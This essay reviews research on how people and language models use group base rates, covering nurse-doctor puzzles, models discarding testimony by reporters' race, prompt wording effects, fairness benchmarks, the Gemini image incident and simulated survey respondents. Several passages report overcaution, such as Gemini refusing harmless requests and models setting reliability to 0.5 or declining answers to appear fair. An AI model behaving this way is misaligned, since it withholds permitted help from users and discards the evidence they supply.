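If nurses never operate, performing surgery shows that someone is a doctor rather than a nurse, and gender adds no information. If some nurses do operate, the man is more likely to be the doctor, although the difference may be tiny. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, point out that nurses perform some surgery, such as removing skin cancers.

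Participants answered the puzzle online, giving their estimates as percentages. Before hearing about any surgery, 81% of them thought the man was more likely to be the doctor, and they put his chance at about 70% on average. The 152 participants who then learned that he had operated raised it to 86%. Another 142 learned that the woman had operated and gave her a 78% chance. Applying Bayes' rule to each person's own figures would have given averages of 88% and 72%. People therefore used the group rate much as a statistician would, but their estimates for the man and the woman differed by only about half as much as their own figures implied.

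### Decisive facts and irrelevant rates

Once someone knows the answer, a group rate should no longer affect their judgment. Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, told 574 visitors to a research website about Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Before learning more, most participants said that the two were equally likely to be the doctor. They also took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how closely people associate names with job titles by how quickly they sort them. Most associated Jonathan with being a doctor. The average score was −0.43, where zero is neutral and negative scores indicate that association.

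Some participants then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. When the researchers asked again, almost all of these participants answered correctly, but their test scores moved only to −0.20, which still favored Jonathan. Scores moved to −0.30 among participants who heard irrelevant facts before retaking the test. The pattern was the same for a scientist and an artist, and for a man and a woman with the invented names Lapper and Affina. When both people were men, the test scores matched the facts.

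Cao and Banaji call the test scores implicit beliefs. The scores may show only that people quickly connect a man's name with a doctor even when they know he is a nurse. Predictions depend more on what people conclude than on how fast they sort words, and the participants' conclusions followed the facts.

A later series of experiments from the same laboratory, with 5,138 participants in all, found errors in people's conclusions too. In one experiment, a charity chose guests solely by profession and usually invited doctors but not nurses. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the charity was to invite particular people.

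| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Doctor | 6.2 | 4.4 |

The ratings in each row should be equal, because gender makes no difference once the profession is known. The researchers call the mistake of rating them differently base-rate intrusion. Some participants may instead have been rating how typical each person was of the profession. Simply favouring men because men are more often doctors would not explain the results, since it would have raised the male nurse's rating.

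The researchers nearly eliminated the error by making three changes together. They removed a statement that the charity would invite more men than women, removed the stated rates of doctors and nurses by gender, and described the guests as specific individuals. The gap between male and female nurses fell from 1.9 points to 0.15, and the gap for doctors fell from 1.8 to 0.25. Making only one or two of the changes helped less. Stating a true group rate can therefore do harm when it is irrelevant to the question, perhaps because people assume that nobody would mention it unless it mattered.

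### Condemning a judgment that people make themselves

Cao and colleagues also asked what people think of someone who uses the group rate openly. They told 199 participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and 93% agreed that the two were equally likely to be doctors. Participants then read a statement by "Person X" that the man was more likely to be a doctor, and rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was. The average rating was 2.3 out of 7.

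The reaction depended on the job. When 604 other participants considered a butcher who had carved up a pig, a firefighter who had put out a fire or a construction worker who had poured concrete, at least a third agreed that the man was more likely to hold the job. They rated Person X only slightly below the midpoint of 4. Base rates don't explain the difference, because men make up a similar share of butchers and doctors. The researchers suggest that people may care more about equality in high-status jobs.

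In another study, 402 participants each received 30 cents and could give some of it to Person X. They gave an average of 10 cents if Person X had said the man and the woman were equally likely to be the doctor, and 4 cents if Person X had said the man was more likely.

The most direct test of inconsistency used the same people for both tasks. First, 348 participants estimated the chance that someone who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot rather than a flight attendant. The average estimate was 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. After some unrelated questions, participants considered the surgery case, and 79% said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. Participants rated Person X 3.3 on average. Even those who rated Person X most harshly had given a man a higher chance of being the pilot than a woman.

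Each participant estimated the chance for either a man or a woman, so nobody had to write down two different numbers for people who had done the same thing. That design makes it easier to be inconsistent without noticing. The starting estimates still show that most participants used gender.

Cao and colleagues offer a defence of the critics. A feminist statistician and a sexist could both make Person X's statement, and if sexists are more common, the statement is evidence of sexism. Participants who thought less of Person X would then be correctly using a different base rate. This could explain why they gave Person X less money. It doesn't explain why they rated the statement as inaccurate, since a statement is no less accurate when a sexist makes it.

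### The same test on two language models

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated these studies on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models whose developers have long since released better ones. For the hospital puzzle, they collected 420 sets of answers from each model and compared them with those of the 294 people in the earlier study.

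| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the man is the doctor, before any evidence | 69–70% | 72–73% | 64–65% |
| Chance that the man is the doctor, if he operated | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Chance that the woman is the doctor, if she operated | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| Answers in which no nurses perform surgery | 35% | 99.3% | 100% |

Both models used the group rate in their starting estimates. In a second study, each model completed the pilot problem 840 times and then rated Person X's statement about surgery in the same conversation. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 out of 7 on all four qualities, and Claude's was 1. The human medians were between 3 and 4. Claude gave the lowest possible score for fairness and justness every time.

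The models differed more when they had imaginary money to share. Across 420 trials, Claude always gave 15 cents to a Person X who called the man and the woman equally likely and nothing to one who favoured the man. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents to both.

Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models, like people, criticize someone else for the kind of reasoning they have just used themselves, and that this hypocrisy is stronger in the models.

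### Whether the models were hypocritical

The models' own numbers undermine that conclusion. Both models almost always gave zero as the share of nurses who perform surgery. If that were true, a man and a woman who had each performed surgery would both certainly be doctors, as in the last row of the first table. Person X would then be wrong to say that the man was more likely to be a doctor, and a model that called the statement inaccurate would be consistent with its own numbers.

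In the pilot problem, the likelihood ratio was infinite in 99.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 95.6% of Claude's, which means that talking to air traffic control proved that someone was the pilot. On those figures, gender again made no difference, so the pilot problem doesn't support the charge either.

Claude's answers also changed with the order of the questions. When the researchers first asked what share of doctors and nurses operate, Claude gave a 100% chance in all 210 sessions that the person who had operated was the doctor, whether that person was a man or a woman. It judged men and women equally, which it approved of when other people did it. When the question about shares came last, its median estimate was 95%.

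Vitali and Banaji consider a different defence, that the models might be responding to a likely sign of prejudice. They answer that each model had just made an equivalent judgment in the same session. But the models clearly favoured the man only when they had no evidence about him, while Person X favoured him after learning that both people had operated. Someone can consistently think that an unknown doctor is probably a man and that a woman who operates is certainly a doctor.

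The same defence applies to some people in the original study, but not most. About 35% said that no nurses perform surgery, so for them "equally likely" was the right answer. The other 65% thought some nurses do, and their estimates usually implied that the man was more likely to be the doctor.

The models' ratings are still hard to justify. Some nurses do operate, so zero is a factual mistake, and no amount of other evidence could correct it, because a model that started from zero would always conclude that a person who had operated was not a nurse. The ratings were also very low for a statement that is at worst slightly wrong. Both models rated Person X just as harshly for the statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. The argument about surgery can't justify those ratings, since plenty of people who aren't butchers have carved up a pig. The models may have been reacting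 to any statement that favoured a man over a woman, without working out whether it was true.

That would be a fault, but it isn't hypocrisy unless the model makes the same judgment itself. A better test would use evidence that leaves doubt about the person's job, such as giving CPR, which doctors and nurses both do. The charge of hypocrisy would be much stronger if a model gave a man who had performed CPR a 70% chance of being the doctor and a woman who had done the same a 30% chance, then condemned someone else for giving the same figures.

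### How much people trust a stated rate

The participants in these studies mostly supplied the group rates themselves. When someone else states a rate, people also have to decide how far to trust it. Welsh and Navarro (2007) argue in *Seeing is Believing* that giving a stated rate little weight can be sensible, though psychologists have often treated it as irrational. A traveller who has seen 999 swans in Europe, all white, and then sees a black one on arriving in Australia shouldn't be 99.9% certain that the next swan will be white.

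In one experiment, 20 people imagined surveying an alien planet. In each scenario, they estimated the true rate from an earlier sample and a smaller new one that pointed the other way. The earlier sample was sometimes recent, local and collected by the participant, and sometimes old, from elsewhere and collected by someone else. Among the 14 participants whose answers suited the analysis, each observation in the less trustworthy earlier sample counted about a quarter as much as a new one.

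A second experiment measured each reason for distrust separately. An earlier observation kept 34% of its weight if it came from another place, 63% if it was old and 62% if someone else had made it. Suppose 15 of 20 earlier observations and one of four new ones were positive. Counting them all equally gives an estimate of 67%. The discount for place reduces it to 56%, and all three discounts together reduce it to 45%.

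These discounts work like the effective sample size that statisticians attach to a stated rate, and they depend on some of the factors the FDA lists for outside data. People accounted less well for the amount of data. In the first experiment, a sample of 200 had less than twice the influence of a sample of 20. The study also can't show that the discounts were the right size, because the planet in the story was invented and there is no way to know how much rates vary from place to place on it. Each participant also saw many versions of the same story, which made the differences in trustworthiness easy to notice. The journal version, Welsh and Navarro (2012), *Seeing is believing*, again found that people relied more on base rates when the data behind them seemed trustworthy.

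### When a model discards what a person reports

It is reasonable to discount information because of its age, place or source, but usually not because of the race of the person who supplies it. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the supplier's race affects how language models treat a report.

In their game, a program chooses one of two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, and the model has to identify which. The model is given the contents of both urns and shown one chip. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour, and the model gives the probability that the participant is telling the truth. Reports are true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this.

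A report with a stated reliability of 0.5 gives no information about which urn was chosen. Suppose the red urn is 70% red, the blue urn is 70% blue, and each is equally likely before the report. If the reporter is right 80% of the time, a report of red has a probability of 0.62 under the red urn (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 0.38 under the blue urn. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which raises the chance of the red urn from 50% to 62%. If the reporter is right 50% of the time, both probabilities are 0.5 and the chance stays at 50%.

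The team ran 6,600 sessions on ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Only the description of the reporter changed, for example from "a Black male professor" to "a white elementary school girl". The table shows how often each model discarded the report by setting the reliability to exactly 0.5.

| Configuration | Black reporter | White reporter |
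|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | 30% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 15% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5, low or high effort | 0% | 0% |

The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, often gave no answer because a safety filter blocked the request. In the sessions that also varied gender and status, this happened for 66% of Black reporters and 41% of white ones.

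The experiment shows that a label can make a model treat identical evidence very differently, and that the direction and size of the difference vary from model to model. It doesn't show that language models in general ignore reports from Black people, because the large gap of 46% against 9% comes from one configuration and Terra discarded more reports from white people.

Low trust in Black people doesn't explain Luna's results. When Luna at high effort assessed a reporter's reliability, it gave Black reporters an average of 0.85 and white reporters 0.81. Including the discarded reports lowered the averages to 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.78 for white reporters. A researcher who left out the discarded reports, as auditors often do with refusals, would conclude that the model slightly favoured Black reporters.

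The models' explanations often mentioned fairness. In one session, Luna wrote that it was not adjusting for a Black professor's race, gender or profession, and then set the reliability at 0.5 because it had no other information about his honesty. Opus similarly wrote that it had no track record for a white participant, but chose 0.9. The models' stated reasons therefore don't explain their numbers very well.

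Luna also responded more to particular words than to the groups they describe. When it discarded reports from a "Black" participant, it cited identity in 65% of its explanations. In Spanish, it cited identity in 70% of cases for "afrodescendiente" but never for "negro".

To ignore a label, a model has to give the same estimate it would have given without the label. In the charity example, this means giving a male nurse and a female nurse the same chance of an invitation, not declining to estimate the chance for either. Luna's approach keeps race out of the stated reasons but also disregards what the person saw. The equivalent mistake in a hospital would be to ignore a patient's account of their symptoms to avoid judging them by their race.

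### Warnings and feedback

Two obvious instructions made the problem worse. Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, running at low effort, that reports were not always accurate. Its average trust in the reporters it still assessed fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77, but the share of reports it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white ones. When the researchers instead told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess everyone in the same way, its treatment of the groups became more equal, but only because it discarded between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including people with no description.

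The researchers also tried scoring the models over several rounds with the same reporter. The score for each round was:

1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. If a reporter is right 80% of the time, a model that predicts 0.8 scores 0.84 on average, and one that predicts 0.5 scores 0.75 every time.

Scoring alone mostly didn't help. Luna, at low effort, discarded at least 97% of reports in the first round and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. This is understandable, because the model never learned which reports were true, and 0.5 guarantees a decent score whether or not the reporter is honest. Sonnet and Terra also discarded most reports. Haiku discarded fewer than before, and Opus still discarded none.

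The results improved when the models were shown whether each report had been true after each round. Luna's average trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over twelve rounds, close to the true rate of 0.80, and it rose equally for Black and white reporters. Luna followed a standard rule that adds one imaginary true report and one imaginary false report to the record, so a reporter who has been right eight times out of ten gets a trust score of 9/12, or 0.75. Opus started with more trust in Black reporters (0.90) than in white ones (0.82), but the difference almost disappeared as the record grew. By the last rounds, the racial gap was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations.

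When a model has a person's track record, it no longer has to guess how honest they are, and the label adds no further information. But someone has to check the person's reports to build that record, which is often impossible in hiring or medical triage, where a model may have to act on a person's first statement. Checks can also be biased, as arrest records show. Without reliable feedback, developers can still run the same case with and without the label and compare the answers, as long as they count every discarded report and refusal.

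## Language models told one thing and shown another

Prompts often combine a statement about a population with examples drawn from it, and the two can disagree. Someone might tell a language model that a disease is rare at a clinic, then paste in 20 patient records, half of which show the disease. A statistician would choose how many observations the statement should count as, but a language model has no setting for this, so researchers have to infer the statement's weight from the model's predictions.

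### Names that contradict the examples

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much text influences a model's predictions, using 25 tasks based on textbook physical formulas. Each task has two inputs with different roles, such as the depth and width of a beam, where depth affects how far the beam bends much more than width does. Every example in the prompt had equal depth and width, so a model could learn which input mattered more only from the names. When the researchers swapped the names without changing the numbers, the predicted relation reversed in 69% of 2,500 comparisons.

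They then replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. A score of +1 means the predictions followed the relation the names implied, and −1 means they followed the opposite one. The table gives the median for five models.

| Examples contradicting the names | Score without names | Score with names |
|---|---|---|
| None of five | 0 | 0.89 |
| All five | −0.86 | −0.24 |

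From these scores the team calculated a prior weight, which is 0 if the names make no difference and 1 if the model ignores the examples:

prior weight = (score with names − score without names) / (1 − score without names)

When all five examples contradict the names, the figures in the table give a weight of 0.62 / 1.86, or 0.33. The weight ranged across tasks from 0.17 for a formula about bending to 1.00 for one about soil strength, where the predictions followed the names even when every example contradicted them. Across models, it ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash.

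When the prompt contained 20 examples, the weight fell towards zero as more of them contradicted the names. In four of the five models, the decline was consistent with Bayes' rule, with the names setting the starting odds and each contradicting example dividing them by a constant. If the names start at odds of 8 to 1 and each contradicting example halves them, three such examples bring the odds to even, so the names count as much as three examples. This is an effective sample size like the one a statistician assigns to a health authority's figure, though nobody chose it.

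Giving the names heavy weight helps when they are right. With no contradicting examples, Gemini's error was 17% and DeepSeek's was 46%. But heavy weighting also makes a model slow to detect that the usual relation doesn't hold.

None of these tasks is about people, and none of the prompts states a statistic. The names only call up what a model learned in training. Physical formulas hold everywhere, while a re-arrest rate can differ between neighbouring counties, so a statement about people should usually get less weight. The experiment shows that a few words can outweigh examples, but not how much weight a model would give to a stated re-arrest rate.

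### Wording, order and approval

Phrasing can also affect whether a model accepts a claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways. They counted a claim as accepted only if the model affirmed the false answer and denied the true one. Across 16 models, claims were accepted more often than average when they were phrased as commands ("Remember that…"), in formal language, with appeals to authority or even in the tone people use with small children. Models accepted claims less often than average when they were hedged or phrased as questions, counterfactuals or reports of what someone else believes.

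Some of these differences are reasonable. It makes sense to trust a figure more when a named authority is behind it and less when it is hedged with "might", but a formal tone or a command adds no evidence. The models had only 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and in two of the three families the larger models accepted fewer false claims, so wording may sway the biggest models less than these results suggest.

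The order of the evidence also matters. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models conflicting evidence. When some of it was misinformation, GPT-5 answered correctly 62% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39%. The models tended to favour whatever came first. When a small Llama model summarized documents about different things with the same name, the first document had 69% of the influence on the summary, although there were about three documents on average. If the same bias applies to statistics, a model would give a group rate more weight simply because it appeared before the person's record.

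Even a statement about what is desirable can shift a model's answer about what is typical. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, along with a grade for each and a claim that more glubbing was either healthier or less healthy. GPT-4 reported the average accurately with either claim, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, its answer shifted towards the recommended amount. Their other experiment, on familiar topics, is less convincing because GPT-4's first number was often close to 3 whatever the topic, including 3.7 for calories eaten in a day.

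### A ranking and four strangers

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR* (later retitled *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*), collected 19 American statistics, including rates of poverty, crime, diabetes and voting, broken down by sex and race. They asked GPT-4o factual questions about which group had the highest or lowest rate. It got 96% right for sex and 55% for race, where guessing would give 50% and 25%.

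Other questions asked the models to choose among four people. In one, a supermarket guard considers which of them is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. The prompt gave only each person's name, age, sex and race. Without added context, the six language models chose each group almost equally often. The team then began some prompts by naming the groups with the highest and lowest rates, and others with a news report about one person.

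| Text before the choice | Choices matching the sex named | Choices matching the race named |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 50% | 25% |
| Ranking, question about the highest | 66–70% | 44–53% |
| Ranking, question about the lowest | 61–65% | 41–45% |
| News report about one person | 54–57% | 35–44% |

Stating the ranking raised matching choices 11 to 28 percentage points above chance, usually more than the news report did. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

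Huang and colleagues also proved that factual accuracy limits how evenly a model can spread its answers. Suppose a model chooses among *k* options and is right a fraction *a* of the time. Its answers are most even when its mistakes are divided equally among the other options. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, the evenness score then cannot exceed:

[−*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1))] / log *k*

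With four options, a model's maximum score is 1 at 25% accuracy, 0.90 at 50%, 0.52 at 80%, and 0 at 100%.

Accuracy and evenness conflict only if someone wants both in answers to the same questions. The team looks for accuracy in the factual questions and evenness in the choices, so a model could be perfect at both.

Their overall fairness score has a different problem. It combines evenness with a measure of whether a model gives the same answers when asked for the highest and the lowest, and a model needs full marks on only one of these to get a perfect score. A model that always picked the man would therefore count as perfectly fair. A model whose choices between men and women matched the ranking as often as GPT-3.5's did on average (69% of the time for the highest and 65% for the lowest) would still score about 0.98.

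### Whether an even choice is the fair one

The test treats random choice among the four people as the ideal, on the principle that group statistics should not be overgeneralized to individuals. The principle is right that group membership cannot establish guilt, since most members of the group with the highest crime rate have committed no crime. But if the group rate is accurate and nothing else is known about a person, the rate does change the probability that the person committed a crime.

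How much it changes the probability depends on numbers that a ranking leaves out. Suppose exactly one of the four people stole something.

| Theft rates in the four people's groups | Chance that the person from the top group did it |
|---|---|
| 1.1%, 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | About 28% |
| 3.0%, 1.0%, 0.6%, 0.4% | About 60% |

The first-ranked and last-ranked groups are the same in both rows, and the best single guess is the same person. A model that always named this person could be making the best guess available or treating a trivial difference as proof of guilt. Its choices would be the same either way, but asking it for four probabilities would show which it was doing.

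Choosing at random is easier to defend as a rule for the guard than using group rates, for the reasons courts give when they refuse to rely on such rates. But it isn't much kinder to the people involved, because a guard who accuses one of the four at random will be wrong three times out of four. With no evidence about any of them, the guard should accuse nobody. In other settings, ignoring group rates could do harm. For example, a clinic with one spare diabetes test has a good reason to offer it to someone from a high-risk group.

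Real decisions also usually come with more information. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) compared vague descriptions of students with concrete measurements. With measurements, the average difference between groups fell from 0.19 to 0.07 on the study's scale, and the difference between socioeconomic groups fell from 0.31 to 0.08. This is roughly what should happen as individual evidence replaces a group average. On one question, though, the labels still affected the models' judgments, and the bias changed direction. The models blamed lack of effort more for working-class and immigrant students than for others when the descriptions were vague but positive, but judged these students more sympathetically than others when given neutral measurements.

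### Google's images of the past

Too little sensitivity to group differences can be equally misleading. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google paused the Gemini app's image tool on 22 February 2024 after complaints about historically inaccurate pictures of people of color. Huang and colleagues mention pictures of black Vikings and Asian Nazis that users had not asked for.

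The next day, Google executive Raghavan (2024) explained the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that anyone who asks for a white veterinarian or a Black teacher should get an image of one.

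The range of people that Google built in was an aim and did not describe any actual population. Aiming for variety is reasonable for a picture of a dog walker, because the request leaves the person's ethnicity open. A request for a German soldier in 1943 leaves very little open. The historical setting is a much better guide to who should appear than any general policy on variety, so it should have overridden the policy.

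A model that always draws from the same distribution can't satisfy both a person who asks for a typical Viking and one who asks for a varied cast for a Viking film.

### When a difference should count

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that the Gemini incident reflects a wider problem. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups identically. Identical treatment is sometimes a mistake. For example, the American military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates.

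The team separates descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on values. It sets aside a third kind, such as completing "The woman worked as…", because it is unclear whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The same statistic can be used in both descriptive and normative questions. For example, the claim that Black Americans are underrepresented in an occupation is descriptive, while the claim that someone should make an extra effort to recruit them is normative.

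The resulting test has 16,000 questions in eight sets, four of each kind. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between groups, and half call for equal treatment. The test produces two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the second half. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 right in the first half and wrongly distinguishes 200 times in the second, it scores 60% and 75%. A model that rarely distinguishes between groups, with 100 right answers and five wrong distinctions, would score 10% and 95%, so neither score is much use alone.

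Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored nearly perfectly on older fairness tests, but rarely exceeded 75% on either of the two new scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models were better at contextual awareness but no better at difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness, even on questions of fact. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to neither sex when told to be fair.

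The descriptive half is the stronger evidence, because the correct answer to a question about employment law doesn't depend on the reader's politics. In the normative half, an answer opposing extra recruitment for Black management analysts counts as wrong, but it may reflect a rejection of affirmative action rather than an error about the employment figures. The team accepts that people will disagree about these values and advises users to choose the sets that suit their purpose.

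### Asking first whether the difference matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer another explanation for the low scores. They think models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out whether a difference matters and what to do about it. Their remedy is to have the model first state whether group membership is relevant, then answer the question.

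The team tested this on ten models with the four normative sets. The two-stage method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set, but this score excludes the questions where groups should be treated equally. The results shown here for GPT-5.6 Luna are calculated from the published accuracy figures and cover both halves of the questions.

| Question set | Correct when the difference matters, direct → two-stage | Correct when equal treatment is due, direct → two-stage |
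|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% → 42% | 97% → 96% |
| Harmful phrases | 27% → 44% | 92% → 94% |
| Affirmative action | 77% → 90% | 44% → 14% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% → 56% | 96% → 65% |

In the first two sets, Luna improved with almost no drawback. In the affirmative action set, it classified the difference as mattering in 97% of cases, when the correct figure was half, so it recommended special efforts for groups that didn't need them according to the answer key. Luna hadn't defaulted to equal treatment on these questions initially. GLM-5.1's results fit the theory better. Asked directly about affirmative action, it was right 12% of the time when the difference mattered and about 99% of the time when it didn't. The two-stage method changed those figures to 79% and 63%.

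Zhang and colleagues also looked inside seven smaller models and found that internal signals associated with equal treatment were usually stronger by default. Switching those signals off made the models worse at recognizing when equal treatment was right. This supports the idea that those models default to equal treatment, but the researchers could not examine Luna this way.

A one-sentence request affected Luna more than the two-stage method did. After Luna's first answer, the team asked it to make sure its answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. The request contained no new facts about any occupation, but Luna's score fell from 77% to 5% on affirmative action questions where the difference mattered and rose from 44% to 100% on questions calling for equal treatment.

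### Who is likely and who should

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would describe a disparity accurately while refusing to act on it, which the normative sets can't show. Each of its 697 scenarios has two candidates with identical qualifications for something such as a job interview or a flat, one from a historically privileged group and the other from a marginalized one. The model is asked who is likely to be chosen and, in a separate prompt, who should be.

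The table covers pairs that differed in race, often along with other characteristics.

| Model | Predicted different outcomes | Recommended different outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78% | 37% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 17% |

The researchers' main measure is the share of equal answers to the "should" question minus the share of equal answers to the "likely" question. It averaged +0.55 for Sonnet and +0.52 for Opus. Both models mostly predicted that the privileged candidate would do better but recommended equal treatment. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, largely because 255 of the scenarios required it to select one candidate when asked who should be chosen. Without that instruction, it scored +0.02 because it treated the candidates equally on both questions.

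A high score doesn't mean that the predictions are accurate. If employers would choose the white candidate in 55 of 100 such pairs, it is true that the white candidate is more likely to be chosen, but it is also fair to say that the two candidates have similar chances. The measure rewards the first answer and penalizes the second. As with the four strangers, a probability would be more informative than either answer.

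The forced choices depended heavily on order. The privileged candidate always came first in the main experiment, and Sonnet seemed to favour that candidate when it had to pick. When the researchers reversed the order, all six models favoured whoever came first. Averaged over both orders, any group preference in Sonnet's hiring decisions slightly favoured the marginalized candidate. An employer who always listed candidates in the same order could mistake the effect of order for prejudice, or fail to notice that order determined who got the interview.

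The gap between description and recommendation also depends on how clearly the prompt specifies which one the model should give. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing one word, such as "likely" or "should", changed a model's average score by as much as 0.46.

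## Simulated survey respondents: group profiles against a person's own answers

Researchers also use language models to predict how people would answer a survey. The simplest method gives the model a question, its possible answers and a demographic profile, such as a married 52-year-old Republican woman in Ohio. The model has to rely on what it learned in training about people like her. Another method, which needs more data about her, adds her answers to earlier surveys or an interview with her, and researchers call the result a digital twin. They can take the prediction from the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, or have it answer many times and count the results.

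### Demographics against personal records

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and repeated it two weeks later. In the latest version, revised in 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 of the survey's questions. The prompts never included the person's answer to the question being predicted.

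| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

People often change their answers, and the last column adjusts for this. An earlier version of the study prominently reported only such normalized figures, which *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes as 0.74 for demographics, 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews with surveys. A score of 0.74 or 0.76 is about what you would get by giving everyone the most common answer. Demographics improved on that baseline by one percentage point, and the fullest personal records by more than 13.

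The model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the team deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript. The team estimates that the interviews explicitly contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten.

Personal records also made the simulated people less stereotyped. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in the simulation with demographics alone, and 0.38 in the simulation with interviews and surveys. Even the simulation with the most information therefore overstated the link between attitudes and ideology.

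But records did not improve predictions of what people did in games played for real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. The model predicted that people would act more in their own financial interest than they did, no matter how much information it was given about them. Three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

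### Better correlation without better accuracy

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers built digital twins from more than 500 answers per person, covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

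| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full personal record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. That is why random answers score as high as 0.629. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who gave higher answers.

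Compared with demographics, the full record raised the correlation by about a third, but the gain in accuracy was tiny and could easily be due to chance. To see how both can be true, suppose five people with identical demographics rate a policy from 1 to 7.

| Person | Real answer | Predicted from demographics | Predicted from personal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 |
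| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Both sets of predictions are off by 0.8 points on average, so both have an accuracy of 0.87. The demographic predictions are exactly right for the three typical people and two points off for A and E. Using the personal records makes the predictions more accurate for A and E but less accurate for B and D. The demographic predictions are the same for everyone, so only the personal predictions separate the policy's critic from its supporter. The personal predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the real answers.

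Someone who wants to know which customers will dislike a product needs the correlation between predicted and real answers. But that correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were two points too high.

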